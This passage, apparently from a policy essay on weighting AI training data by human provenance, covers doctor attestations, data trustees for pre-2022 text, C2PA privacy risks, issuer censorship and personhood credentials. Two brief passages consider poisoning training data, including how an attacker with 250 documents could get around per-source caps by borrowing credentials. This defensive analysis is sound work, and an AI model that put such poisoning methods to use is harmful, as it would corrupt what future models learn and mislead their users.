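Someone who doubts an answer could follow the links from the app back to the chapter. The economic argument is that text is hard to charge for because it is easy to copy, but a competitor who scrapes the chapter still can't produce the doctor's signed agreement. If buyers care about the agreement, doctors can sell it even when their text is free to read.

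Demand for attestations could come from regulators, insurers, consumers, developers who want an advantage over rivals that train on copied output, and public bodies and companies that require attestations in their purchasing rules. Purchasing rules look like the most realistic start, because a single health service could insist on attestations without waiting for a new law. Consumers seem the least likely source, since most people choose a chatbot by its answers and price.

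The proposal's supporters acknowledge several objections. Buyers may not care about attestations, and a rival without them may be cheaper and give equally good answers. People may take a doctor's involvement in training as proof that a given answer is right. Companies may hire doctors to write worthless text so that they can advertise the number of doctors. Detailed attestations can expose private information, and vague ones are little more than advertising. Contributors may become visible but no better paid, unless unions or contracts give them bargaining power. People would also have to trust whoever certifies the statements instead of the developers, and the need for certification could shut out small developers who can't afford it.

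Most of these objections apply to weighting too, but a developer who found that confirmed text made models more accurate would want the records even if no customer asked about them. The missing training experiments therefore matter for the economics as well as the science.

### Access to human text

If a record of human origin makes text more valuable, whoever already holds a lot of text with such a record gains. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, raises this concern. It compares text from before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments sought out because it was free of fallout. Companies that ran email, messaging or spell-checking services before 2022 have huge private stores of human text that a newcomer can't collect today.

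The researchers find that European competition law would be slow to help. A newcomer would have to show that the company holding the data dominates its market and abuses that position by withholding the data, and the company could still justify its refusal, perhaps on privacy grounds. Germany added a rule on access to data in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective. They suggest a *data trustee*, an independent body that would store human text from before 2022, add later text that it can verify, and give developers access on fair terms. Part of the fees could go to the people who contributed most.

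The case for urgency rests on model collapse, but experiments that keep the original text in the training set suggest that this danger is smaller than the comparison with steel implies. Old Common Crawl snapshots are also public. A trustee would still be useful for provenance because it could hash and time-stamp its collection now, before text from future models can get in. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that one enormous store of private messages would be a disaster if anyone broke into it, and a tempting place to plant false text. The safest choice may be not to collect private messages at all.

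### Privacy and the power of issuers

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA acknowledges in its own harms analysis that its tools may contribute to human rights violations and that governments could misuse them. Creators are supposed to be able to choose whether to include their name or location, but details they later redact may still be accessible. The report also warns that a missing record can count against content.

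Provenance weighting would turn that side effect into a rule. People would be less free to leave out their names if doing so reduced their influence. An issuer would also gain a power that certificate authorities don't have today. It could refuse or revoke an opposition newspaper's certificate to reduce what future models learn from the newspaper, and readers might never notice. Having several competing issuers in different countries would limit this power. So would a rule that a certificate only establishes who signed, while the weight depends on the results of random checks. An honest newspaper that lost its certificate could then move to another issuer and keep its record of accuracy.

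*Personhood credentials* are a partial answer to the privacy problem. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed them in a 2024 paper of the same name. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them at most one credential. The holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so two websites can't combine their data to follow the same person.

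The council employee could use such a credential to publish the allegation as a verified person without giving a name. Credentials would also make it harder for one attacker to pose as many publishers. If developers accepted at most 50 documents per credential, instead of per publisher, an attacker with 250 documents would need five people willing to lend their credentials, rather than five websites. That would be harder, but an attacker with money could find them.

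A credential shows that a person holds an account, not that the person wrote the text or that the text is true. It should therefore cap the total weight one source can receive, not add weight to each text. Credentials also need their own issuers, and people who lack identity papers or have good reason to avoid their government may be unable to get one.
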